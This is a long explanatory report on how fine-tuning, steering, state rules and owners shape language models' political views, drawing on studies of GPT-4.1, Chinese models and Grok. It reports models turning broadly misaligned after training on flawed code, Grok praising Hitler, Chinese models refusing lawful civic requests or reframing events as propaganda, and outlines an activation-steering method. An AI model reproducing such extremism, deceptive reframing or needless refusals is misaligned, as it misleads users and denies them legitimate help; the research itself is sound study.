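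Tests without a judge gave similar results. When the models had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of 159 questions, the original chose the left-coded one 70 per cent of the time, the right-leaning economics model 42 per cent and the left-leaning one 86 per cent. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties, the original model agreed most with the Greens. Left-leaning economics moved it closest to Die Linke, a party further to the left, and right-coded musical taste moved it closest to the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. But training on right-leaning economics fell well short of converting the model, which still agreed most with the Greens.

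A developer who checked only whether fine-tuning had damaged a model's general abilities would miss the political change. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the original model scored 94.6 per cent and every politically trained model scored within one point of that. The only large drop, to 78.4 per cent, was in a model trained on false claims about food safety.

The effect was smaller in Gemma-3, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Training on right-leaning economics shifted it by −0.04, and training on left-leaning economics shifted it by +0.09. The researchers used a different training method for Gemma, so the difference may not be due to the model itself.

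They also tried a simple remedy, mixing the economics answers with an equal number of answers to everyday and coding requests. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and its answers still differed significantly from the original model's on all ten topics. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank to −0.02, with significant differences on only two topics. The original GPT-4.1 had written the everyday answers, so training on them probably pulled both models back towards its usual way of answering, including its lean to the left. That would help to cancel a shift to the right but not one to the left.

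### Extreme answers

The extremity scores come from two sets of 85 prompts. One set is designed to draw out extreme right-wing content, such as race science and antisemitism, and the other extreme left-wing content, such as excuses for communist atrocities or support for political violence.

When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning economics model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences, not discrimination. The left-leaning model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it, but this is weaker evidence because the user had asked for the strongest case for violent revolution. The clearest failure came from the model trained to express a taste for country music, which answered an open question about Jewish people with antisemitic claims about their power.

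A model's extremity doesn't always match its ideology, though. The right-leaning economics model scored slightly higher on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones. The balanced and right-leaning economics models both scored 0.28 on the right-wing prompts. When the researchers repeated the right-wing test with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.40 and the balanced model scored 0.29, still about twice the original model's 0.14.

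Fine-tuning may therefore have both taught the model an ideology and weakened its general reluctance to say extreme things. Graham and colleagues note that earlier research found some loss of safety after almost any fine-tuning. This general loss can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on a careful scientist's answers about food safety scored only 0.15 on both sets of prompts.

### Why balanced data moved the model

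Fine-tuning on balanced economics data shifted the model to the right on all ten topics, by an average of 0.05. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, it moved the model from −8.38 to −3.50, further right than the right-leaning data did (−4.00). In Gemma, balanced economics data also caused a larger rightward shift (−0.06) than right-leaning economics data did.

This is probably because the original model was already left of centre. A textbook answer that gives efficiency as much weight as equality is to the right of what GPT-4.1 would normally write, so training the model to imitate it moves the model to the right. Some of that shift may be an improvement, because it is measured from the original model, which was not neutral.

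The same caution applies to the right-leaning data. On 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, the original model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. After the model was trained on right-leaning economics, its answers were almost equally close to both. By that measure, the slanted data made the model more balanced, but it also made it more likely to discuss race in ways the original would have resisted.

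### Taking on a character

The leading explanation of ideological generalisation is that, during fine-tuning, a model in effect infers what kind of person would write the answers and then takes on that character everywhere. People who write about the harm done by high taxes often have views on policing too, and a model can pick up such connections from its pretraining text. A model fine-tuned on economics could instead learn a rule that applies only to economics, but Graham and colleagues cite research suggesting that a broad character is easier to learn.

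Their own experiments give some support to this explanation, because the style of the training answers affected the size of the shifts, as did their content. When Claude rewrote the economics answers in a friendly chatbot style but kept every argument, the shifts shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 and from +0.20 to +0.16. A friendly assistant who happens to favour low taxes may be a less distinctive character than a free-market professor.

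One version of the food safety data gave accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination. Training a model on it made the model's answers about health much more credulous, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). The model's score for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions also fell, from 0.74 to 0.58. Since the advice was sound, the tone must have produced most of the change.

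A model fine-tuned on a snobbish professor's answers about classical music gave more right-wing answers about personal relationships but slightly more left-wing ones about the environment. This makes sense if the model is imitating a particular sort of professor, but it is hard to explain if fine-tuning simply shifts a model's answers on every topic in the same political direction.

### Evidence from misbehaving models

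The best-known example of narrow training with broad effects involves computer code rather than politics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of ordinary questions, while the original gave none. For instance, it praised Nazi ideology and proposed that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

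In one control experiment, they trained a model on the same flawed code, but the user had requested it, for example for teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The code was identical, so the difference seems to have come from the implied intention, since secretly planting security flaws is what a malicious programmer would do.

The parallel with ideology is incomplete, because bad code is harmful in itself, unlike a defensible answer about taxes. The effects of prompting also differ. When Graham and colleagues put the flawed code in a prompt, the model didn't become misaligned, whereas left-leaning economics examples in a prompt produced most of the political shift that fine-tuning did.

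Other researchers have looked for the character in the model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a pattern, called the "toxic persona", that responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Activating it artificially pushes an ordinary model towards misbehaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models. Strengthening one of them made a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62 per cent of its answers, and the researchers could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on bad code thus seems to bring out characters the model already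 learned from its pretraining text.

The character a model adopts after fine-tuning doesn't have to be a villain. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, which the researchers called "weird generalization".

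### Do characters come with politics?

The explanation also requires that taking on a character changes a model's political answers, and experiments with prompts suggest that it does. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked seven open models to take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, whose short descriptions gave details such as jobs and interests. Without added political labels, the answers covered between 14 and 35 per cent of the test's political space in the smallest models and up to 49 per cent in the largest. Larger models may be better at working out a person's politics from other details.

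*Persona Perspectives* (2026) prompted models to write as liberals or conservatives and examined how they internally represented the 10,000 most common English words. Representations consistent with the viewpoint appeared in the second half of the model's layers. A change in how a model represents ordinary words could affect its answers on almost any subject. But both studies used prompts, and fine-tuning may work differently.

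In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small open models on one topic at a time. They then compared the activity of the models' neurons, the small units that do much of the computation. Some neurons, which they call general political neurons, differed between the two versions whatever the topic, while others differed on only one topic. When the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model, that model's answers moved right across all the topics.

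If those neurons carried the whole effect, freezing them during fine-tuning should stop a slant from spreading to other topics. The researchers report that freezing them reduced the spread by about 20 per cent, although their figures for one Llama model show the average error falling from 0.63 to 0.42, which is closer to a third. Either way, most of the spread remained. Finding general political neurons also doesn't show that the model has taken on a character, because they could simply control how far left or right its answers lean.

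### Results that don't fit

Terry tested the character explanation on what should have been an easy case. He fine-tuned one copy of an open Qwen model to name teams from the American South when asked about its favourite sports team, and another to name teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, the two copies gave similar answers to nine political questions. Both became more favourable to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one.

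The copies were also inconsistent. When asked to explain its rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes gave 9 as the intended rating, and sometimes argued for marriage equality. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions of any kind, or simply made them less coherent.

In the musical taste experiment, by contrast, an equally small dataset moved GPT-4.1 clearly to the right or left. The training answers may explain the difference. The sports data contained only team names, while the music data also gave reasons, such as a preference for children's songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy". That reason is a moral judgement, which reveals much more about the speaker than a team name does. But the two experiments also used different models and training settings, so the cause remains uncertain.

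The models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose "right" when asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, and those trained on left-leaning economics became more likely to choose "left". Neither ideology involves a preference for turning one way, so the models probably connected the political and spatial meanings of the words. Some of the spread to other topics might come from similar associations rather than from a change in character.

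Graham and colleagues say that the cause is still unknown. They couldn't look inside GPT-4.1, and nobody has yet shown that a single internal character produces its political shifts, as researchers have for emergent misalignment in other models. Researchers could test this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, developers can also use them to flag training examples likely to change a model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss. That would be useful here, because all the political datasets had passed moderation.

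### Partisan models and steering

Researchers had been deliberately building partisan models for some time. In a 2024 study, David Rozado, who also gave 11 political tests to 24 models, showed that fine-tuning on a limited amount of politically aligned text was enough to steer a model's ideology. The same year, Kai Chen and colleagues found that training a model on political content about one topic changed its stance on others.

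Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, trained models on Marxist texts and examined the distances between political words in them. Training a small model on Trotskyist texts reduced the distance between "fascism" and "capitalism" from 2,199 to 385 and increased the distance between "communism" and "authoritarianism" from 1,523 to 5,345. He describes the words as cherry-picked, so these examples illustrate the effect but can't establish its overall size.

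Researchers can also use partisan models to calibrate tests of political bias. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ChatGPT 3.5 on liberal and conservative material to make Left-GPT and Right-GPT, and made a similar pair from a small Llama model. They used these models to calibrate a 105-item test, since a good item should separate models with known and opposite slants. They concluded that ordinary models often avoid political questions instead of taking a side.

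A model can acquire a slant without any retraining at all. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, did this through attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on as it writes the next one. The method has three steps:

1. Record the average activity of the attention heads for each of two opposing political classes of text.
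2. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction.
3. Push the heads' activity along that direction while the model answers.

The researchers tried this with the Political Compass Test in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, and report that it reliably shifted the model's ideology. Kim and colleagues (2025) did something similar using a scale that places American legislators between liberal and conservative. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) separates several dimensions of political opinion so that researchers can detect or change each one individually.

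Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can switch the slant off again. It also shows that an ordinary model can already speak for different sides without further training, which fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a character more than it creates one. But we can't tell from a shift on a political quiz whether steering also makes a model more credulous or extreme.

### From a narrow dataset to a whole doctrine

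The experiments by Graham and colleagues used small datasets and mainly one model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced with much more capable models. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each dataset, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Models did most of the scoring and checked which answers count as left-wing or right-wing. The researchers chose the test topics by hand and may have missed shifts elsewhere. They also didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Those models may be affected too, since Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have found emergent misalignment in some of them.

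A one-ideology model differs more fundamentally from all of these copies because its developer would supply answers on most political subjects, not just taxes, and would want the slant to spread. This broader training could make the model's behaviour more predictable. Two hundred answers in favour of free markets could come from a libertarian, a corporate lobbyist or a conservative with racist opinions, and the answers give the model little evidence of which. A developer who wanted a libertarian could add answers that reject racism, defend free speech and oppose police powers, which would leave the model less room to get the rest of the character wrong.

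More training could also make the character stronger. When the researchers trained Gemma on the economics data for longer, its answers on other topics shifted further. None of these studies trains a model on a whole doctrine and then measures its behaviour outside politics. A careful developer might get a model that argues consistently for the doctrine and is harmless on every other subject, or one whose medical advice also reflects the doctrine. The narrow experiments make the second outcome plausible enough to test for, but they don't show how likely it is.

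## What happens when an owner or a state fixes a model's political line?

A model's owner, or a government with power over the owner, can fix what the model will say about politics so that no user can change it. Researchers have studied this most closely in China, where the law specifies which political content developers must keep out. The best-known case involving an owner is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X.

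### System prompt, filter or weights

How easily people can notice a hard-coded line, or get rid of it, depends on where it sits.

| Location | Who can see it | Who can remove it | Does it travel with copies of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, and users if the operator publishes it | The operator, within minutes | No |
| Filter | The operator, though users may notice a blocked answer | The operator | Usually not |
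| Weights | Nobody directly, though testers can infer it from answers | Anyone who has the weights and can retrain them | Yes |

Filtering is sometimes visible to users. When Liu and colleagues sent political requests to Alibaba's Qwen, the platform answered some of them with an error message about a failed data inspection. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes manual tests in which services ended and deleted whole conversations.

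When a political line is trained into a model's weights, there is no text of it for anyone to read. Earlier research traced the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, to both its weights and DeepSeek's own service. Outsiders who download the weights can retrain the model to change its line, but people who only have the app can't. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a copy of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original censored.

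### What Chinese rules require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Their main political duties are:

- **Content (Article 4):** services must uphold the "Core Socialist Values". They must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability.
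- **Correction (Article 14):** a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter to the authorities.
- **Approval (Article 17):** services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the state.
- **Foreign services (Article 20):** if a service from abroad breaks the rules, the authorities can use technical measures against it.

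Article 4 also bans discrimination and protects privacy and intellectual property. Political control is therefore only one of its purposes, but regulators do enforce it. The Cyberspace Administration of China ran a campaign from April to July 2025 and afterwards named companies that it said had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. According to CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025.

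A more detailed national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect that month. It sets requirements for every stage at which a political line can enter a model. Developers must not collect training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". They should keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly. At least 90 per cent of a model's answers to a bank of test questions must be free of 31 listed risks, the first of which is incitement to subvert state power.

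That last requirement applies to the model's raw output, so developers can't meet it by filtering the answers. They therefore have a reason to train the political line into the weights, which means any copies they release abroad will also have it. The standard also requires models that run on a user's own device to include a keyword filter.

The rules also set targets for refusals. Developers prepare one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample but no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail. To pass, a model has to discuss the political system without harming the national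 image, and this gives developers an incentive to train it to give the official account.

It's unclear how strictly officials apply the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but they use it when deciding which services to register. Its American translators doubt that officials can enforce the more demanding parts. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were among the organisations that helped to draft it.

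China keeps adding rules. Five agencies' measures on chatbots that imitate people took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins lists "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of the past that contradict the Communist Party's, among the content the measures prohibit. The legislature's plans for 2025 and 2026 include a general AI law, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that there is no official draft.

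### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu tested whether models from China censor more than others. They took 145 questions about Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually, and events that the government had censored on social media. They put every question to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations each.

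When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even with refusals excluded.

Some of the answers were badly wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, said that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a clean space for its citizens. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8 per cent, within the American range. A false answer from a Chinese model is therefore not always a sign of censorship, and the Liu Xiaobo answer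 could be an ordinary fabrication by a weak model.

Pan and Xu considered two other explanations for the refusals. The models refused only somewhat less in English, which suggests that Chinese-language training text was not the whole cause. If it were, switching to English should have removed most of the gap. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, whereas models that were simply poorer or more cautious should also refuse more on harmless subjects.

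ChatGLM, which refused least often, was also the only one of the four models released before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its lower refusal rate equally well. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a cause.

### The same petition in Canada and in China

A model that refuses half of all questions about protest may be carrying out a censor's policy, or it may refuse anything that sounds like trouble. The refusal rate alone doesn't show which. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu et al., September 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two.

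The test covered ten models: four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), and two small open models, one from each country.

Their first test was the usual comparison between groups of models. The researchers matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful non-political ones and checked whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse the political ones. The difference was 18.4 percentage points in the expected direction. But there are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about a quarter of them produced a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference vanished. Comparisons of refusal rates by country can evidently depend on which models are in the sample.

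The main experiment compared each model with itself. The researchers wrote requests from an ordinary citizen about 18 policies, such as the minimum wage or rules for online speech, and varied three things:

- **Setting:** the request named two cities in China, in a foreign democracy or in a fictional place. Apart from the city names and the word for the government, the text was identical.
- **Activity:** the citizen wanted help either to organise other people, for example in a petition, strike or peaceful protest, or to research and write something alone.
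- **Direction:** the citizen either supported the government's policy or opposed it.

This gave 216 political requests, all for lawful and nonviolent activities. The researchers added 12 requests about nonpolitical events such as a charity book drive. The table shows the percentage of political requests that each group refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
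|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| American | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Small open models | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

Kimi, for example, gave a citizen a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it declined and pointed the citizen to official channels. The activity was the same, so general caution can't explain the difference. Naming a real city can't explain it either, since the Chinese models treated foreign and fictional cities almost alike.

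The activity mattered too. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings:

| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Write alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

On average, the models refused requests that involved organising 27 points more often, and requests that opposed the government 15 points more often. They refused to help organise a rally for the government more often than they refused to help write criticism of it. This fits the theory that censors fear organising more than opinion. For non-political events, organising raised refusals by only 8 points, so the models weren't just avoiding all requests to organise something.

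The models were less selective than the theory's ideal censor, however, because they refused 42 per cent of requests to write criticism alone. They do seem able to tell criticism from mobilisation. When the researchers asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three never refused and correctly labelled 95 per cent of the requests for criticism alone as non-mobilising. The fourth, Doubao, sometimes refused even to classify requests to organise in China.

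The researchers also repeated the experiment on the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising was about the same, at 29 points. The gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20, partly because the models more often dodged requests without openly refusing them. They did this in 23 per cent of their answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English.

### Why this doesn't prove that regulation is the cause

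The experiment shows that changing the country in a request changes the answer. It can't show why, because the researchers changed the requests and not the law. Chinese and American models differ in their training text, design and fine-tuning as well as in the regulations that apply to them.

American models refused almost no requests set in foreign or fictional places, but they refused 23 per cent of those set in China. They also refused 15 per cent of all requests to organise. Nearly all of those refusals must have concerned China, so the American models refused more than 40 per cent of requests to organise something there. Chinese regulators don't license GPT-5.5 or Claude, so something else probably explains these refusals. The models may have refused in order to protect a user who could be arrested, or they may have learned from their training text that protest in China is dangerous.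 Either explanation could also account for part of the Chinese models' behaviour.

Liu and colleagues name three possible causes: developers who make their models refuse too much because the penalties for refusing too little are worse, safety training that carries over to political topics, and the content of the training data. Waight and colleagues argue that state media can influence the training data even where the state doesn't regulate the developer.

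Regulation is still a likely cause of much of the difference. The rules require developers to restrict this kind of content, regulators test models for it, and the gap between Chinese and American models is large. Stronger proof would need a comparison such as one between two versions of the same model, trained by the same company, one for a market with the rules and one for a market without them.

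### Answering instead of refusing

Counting refusals misses a model that answers every question with the government's version of events. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers that four small open models gave to hostile questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xinjiang. An answer could belong to more than one category.

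| Model | Developer | Accurate | Propaganda framing | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | DeepSeek | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

An audit of refusals would rank GLM as the most censored of the four models, although it was by far the most accurate, while Qwen and DeepSeek would look completely open. The Chinese question set had only 16 prompts, so the 32 answers from each model aren't 32 independent tests. But a small sample can't explain a difference between 94 per cent and zero, and a second reviewer largely agreed about which answers were propaganda.

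The contrast also shows that being made in China doesn't determine how a model behaves, and even one company's models can differ. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of Frank's English questions about China in accurate detail. In Chinese, it refused nearly a fifth of them, and an AI judge gave the rest an average of 3.75 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda). Zhipu's GLM-4 scored 1.08 on the same scale. Buyl and colleagues likewise found that Chinese models divide into internationally and domestically focused ones. A developer that hopes for foreign customers has a commercial reason to be less strict. The 2023 rules cover services for the public in China, so a company that publishes weights for researchers may have more freedom than one that runs a chatbot there.

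Frank also found that Alibaba's newer models relied less on refusal. Qwen2.5 refused one of the 16 Chinese prompts, Qwen3 refused four and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none. Meanwhile, the propaganda score rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5. With so few prompts, the differences in refusals could easily be noise, especially since refusals rose before they fell.

A much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), found a similar trend in models that interpret pictures. The study tested seven Chinese models and two others on politically sensitive images in Chinese and English, collecting 21,708 answers. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer advanced the Chinese government's account. The table shows the results for four generations of Qwen.

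| Model | Government's framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Most of these answers replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. A model described a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade, and a detention camp in Xinjiang as a vocational training centre. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73 per cent of the refusals but less than 5 per cent of the reframed answers. Users can miss reframed answers too, because a description of a parade, unlike a refusal, may give them no reason to look elsewhere.

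The rise across generations could have happened without Alibaba training its newer models to be more political. The study found that the framing depends on whether a model recognises what a picture shows. A newer model probably recognises more dissidents and protests, so it has more opportunities to apply a line that older models already had. Its answers are also about four times as long, which leaves more room for slanted remarks. Users get more propaganda in either case, but the developer's intentions matter for working out whether the state has changed its strategy. The standard's limit on refusals would encourage such a change, and the standard builds on technical guidance from February 2024, before most of these models appeared, but no study has shown that the limit had this effect.

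Yang and colleagues are less certain about the gap between countries. When Claude rated the answers, Chinese models used the government's framing about 3.2 times as often as the two models from outside China. When a second AI model or human experts rated them, the ratio was 1.6. With only two models from outside China, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The language of the question had a clearer effect. Every model used the government's framing more often in Chinese than in English.

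### Grok and its owner

No law required xAI to give Grok a political line. Musk said in 2023 that he wanted a "maximum truth-seeking AI" and accused rivals of training theirs to be politically correct. When a test that December placed Grok on the left, he promised to move it closer to neutral. In June 2025, Grok wrote in reply to a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer objectively false and said he was working on it. A few days later, he proposed using Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining it on the result.

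xAI had already had trouble with Grok's system prompt twice that year. In February, users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company withdrew it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it started to publish Grok's system prompts.

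On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. In the prompt it published that weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X. It suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white activism, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

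Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the software around the model. The change, it said, had been active for 16 hours and had revived old instructions that told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said these instructions had led Grok to echo extremist posts on X, and that the underlying model was not at fault.

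This account fits the speed of both the change and the repair, since nobody can retrain a large model overnight, but it's incomplete. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one widely shared example, Grok introduced the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigoted post in the thread. The instructions didn't mention Jews or Hitler either, so that material must have come from the model's training or from posts it read. xAI wanted a model that would offend people on the left, but a few sentences about tone were enough to make Grok praise Hitler for 16 hours. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier similarly found that pushing a model in one political direction can produce extreme answers that nobody asked for.

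Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after the posts, showed another way an owner can influence a model. When users asked for its opinion on Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering, although its system prompt did not tell it to. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but, as xAI's product, should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company then added an instruction for Grok to base its answers on independent analysis.

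The New York Times reported in September 2025 that xAI's changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of a set of political questions, although some answers on social issues had moved left. In the audits from 2026, Grok still gave many left-leaning answers in English, but in Swedish it was to the right of its rivals on migration and crime. Musk can change Grok's instructions whenever he likes, but he hasn't produced a consistently right-wing model, perhaps because Grok retains most of what it learned from its training text.

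### Compulsion, openness and the ability to leave

The most obvious difference between the two cases is that a state can force developers to follow its line. A Chinese developer that ignored Article 4 could lose the right to offer its service, whatever its owner thought of the Party. Musk chose Grok's line, and he or a future owner could drop it at any time. One person's choice can be more erratic than a law, as Grok's users found in July 2025, but it doesn't bind xAI's competitors.

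Neither China nor xAI is clearly more open. China publishes its rules, and companies such as Alibaba publish weights that outsiders can test and retrain. But the keyword lists and banks of forbidden questions are not public, and users get no warning when an answer has been reframed. xAI publishes system prompts and has released the weights of some older versions of Grok. But outsiders couldn't tell from a published prompt that Grok 4 would look up Musk's opinions, and they can't easily check xAI's account of the surrounding software.

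The ability to switch to another model matters most to users. An American who dislikes Grok can open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini within a minute. Avoiding Grok altogether is harder on X, where it replies in public and people read its answers without having chosen it. Someone in China can also switch between chatbots that differ from one another, but every registered service must follow the same state content rules, and China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023.

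People outside China can avoid Chinese models if they know which model they are using. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies may build products on Chinese models and unintentionally pass on the censorship. A German student might ask a homework app built on Qwen about Tibet and get a fluent answer. If the app doesn't name the underlying model, the student has no particular reason to ask a different one.

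## Is a model with only one ideology inherently authoritarian?

A model can be authoritarian because it expresses authoritarian attitudes, or because somebody uses it to control what people learn and say. Attitudes are easier to test, because psychologists have long had questionnaires to measure them in people, and researchers now give the same ones to language models.

### How psychologists measure authoritarian attitudes

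The philosopher Theodor Adorno and three colleagues published the F-scale in 1950 (the F stands for fascism). They looked to personality to explain why people came to support fascism and antisemitism. Their scale covers nine traits, including submission to authority, superstition and an excessive concern with sex. One of its statements is that an insult to our honour should always be punished.

Other psychologists criticised the F-scale's statements and its statistics, and in 1981 Bob Altemeyer replaced it with the right-wing authoritarianism scale. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, describe its three components:

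- **Submission:** accepting what those in authority say and do, and complying without needing any further reason.
- **Aggression:** harming people or groups in the belief that proper authority approves.
- **Conventionalism:** strong commitment to society's traditional norms.

Despite its name, the scale tests for loyalty to established authority rather than support for conservative parties. A devoted Soviet communist could score much higher than a conservative who defends free speech and distrusts the police. But the scale does overlap with social conservatism. Some versions include a statement that gay people are as healthy and moral as anybody else, and a traditional believer might disagree with it without wanting the state to punish anyone. It therefore helps to look at the three components separately.

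Psychologists also measure authoritarianism on the left. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) uses a 39-item scale that Thomas Costello and colleagues published in 2022. High scorers tend to support censorship, revolutionary violence and aggression against people at the top of a hierarchy. Psychologists dispute this scale more than the right-wing one, but a doctrine that rejects every existing authority could still be authoritarian in this sense if it calls for silencing its opponents.

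### Fifteen questionnaires and a thousand ordinary tasks

Einwiller and colleagues built a benchmark to find out whether models that agree with authoritarian statements also write authoritarian text. They tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States, all in English. Fourteen were finished models, and the other three were unfinished training stages of one American model, Olmo 3.

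The table describes the four parts of the benchmark. The last column gives the correlation between the finished models' scores on each part and their scores on the realistic tasks, with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Test | What the model does | Correlation with realistic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, fixed answers | Picks a level of agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires | 0.01 (−0.47 to 0.61) |
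| Questionnaires, written answers | Reasons about the same statements in its own words | 0.65 (0.02 to 0.91) |
| Scenarios | Chooses one of five actions in each of 120 situations | 0.56 (−0.05 to 0.86) |
| Realistic tasks | Carries out 1,000 writing requests on political issues, such as drafting a policy statement | – |

Every model gave a substantial share of authoritarian answers to the questionnaires. When the models wrote their own answers, estimates of that share ranged from 15 to 79 per cent. In the realistic tasks, only about 1 to 8 per cent of texts endorsed an authoritarian view without enough criticism.

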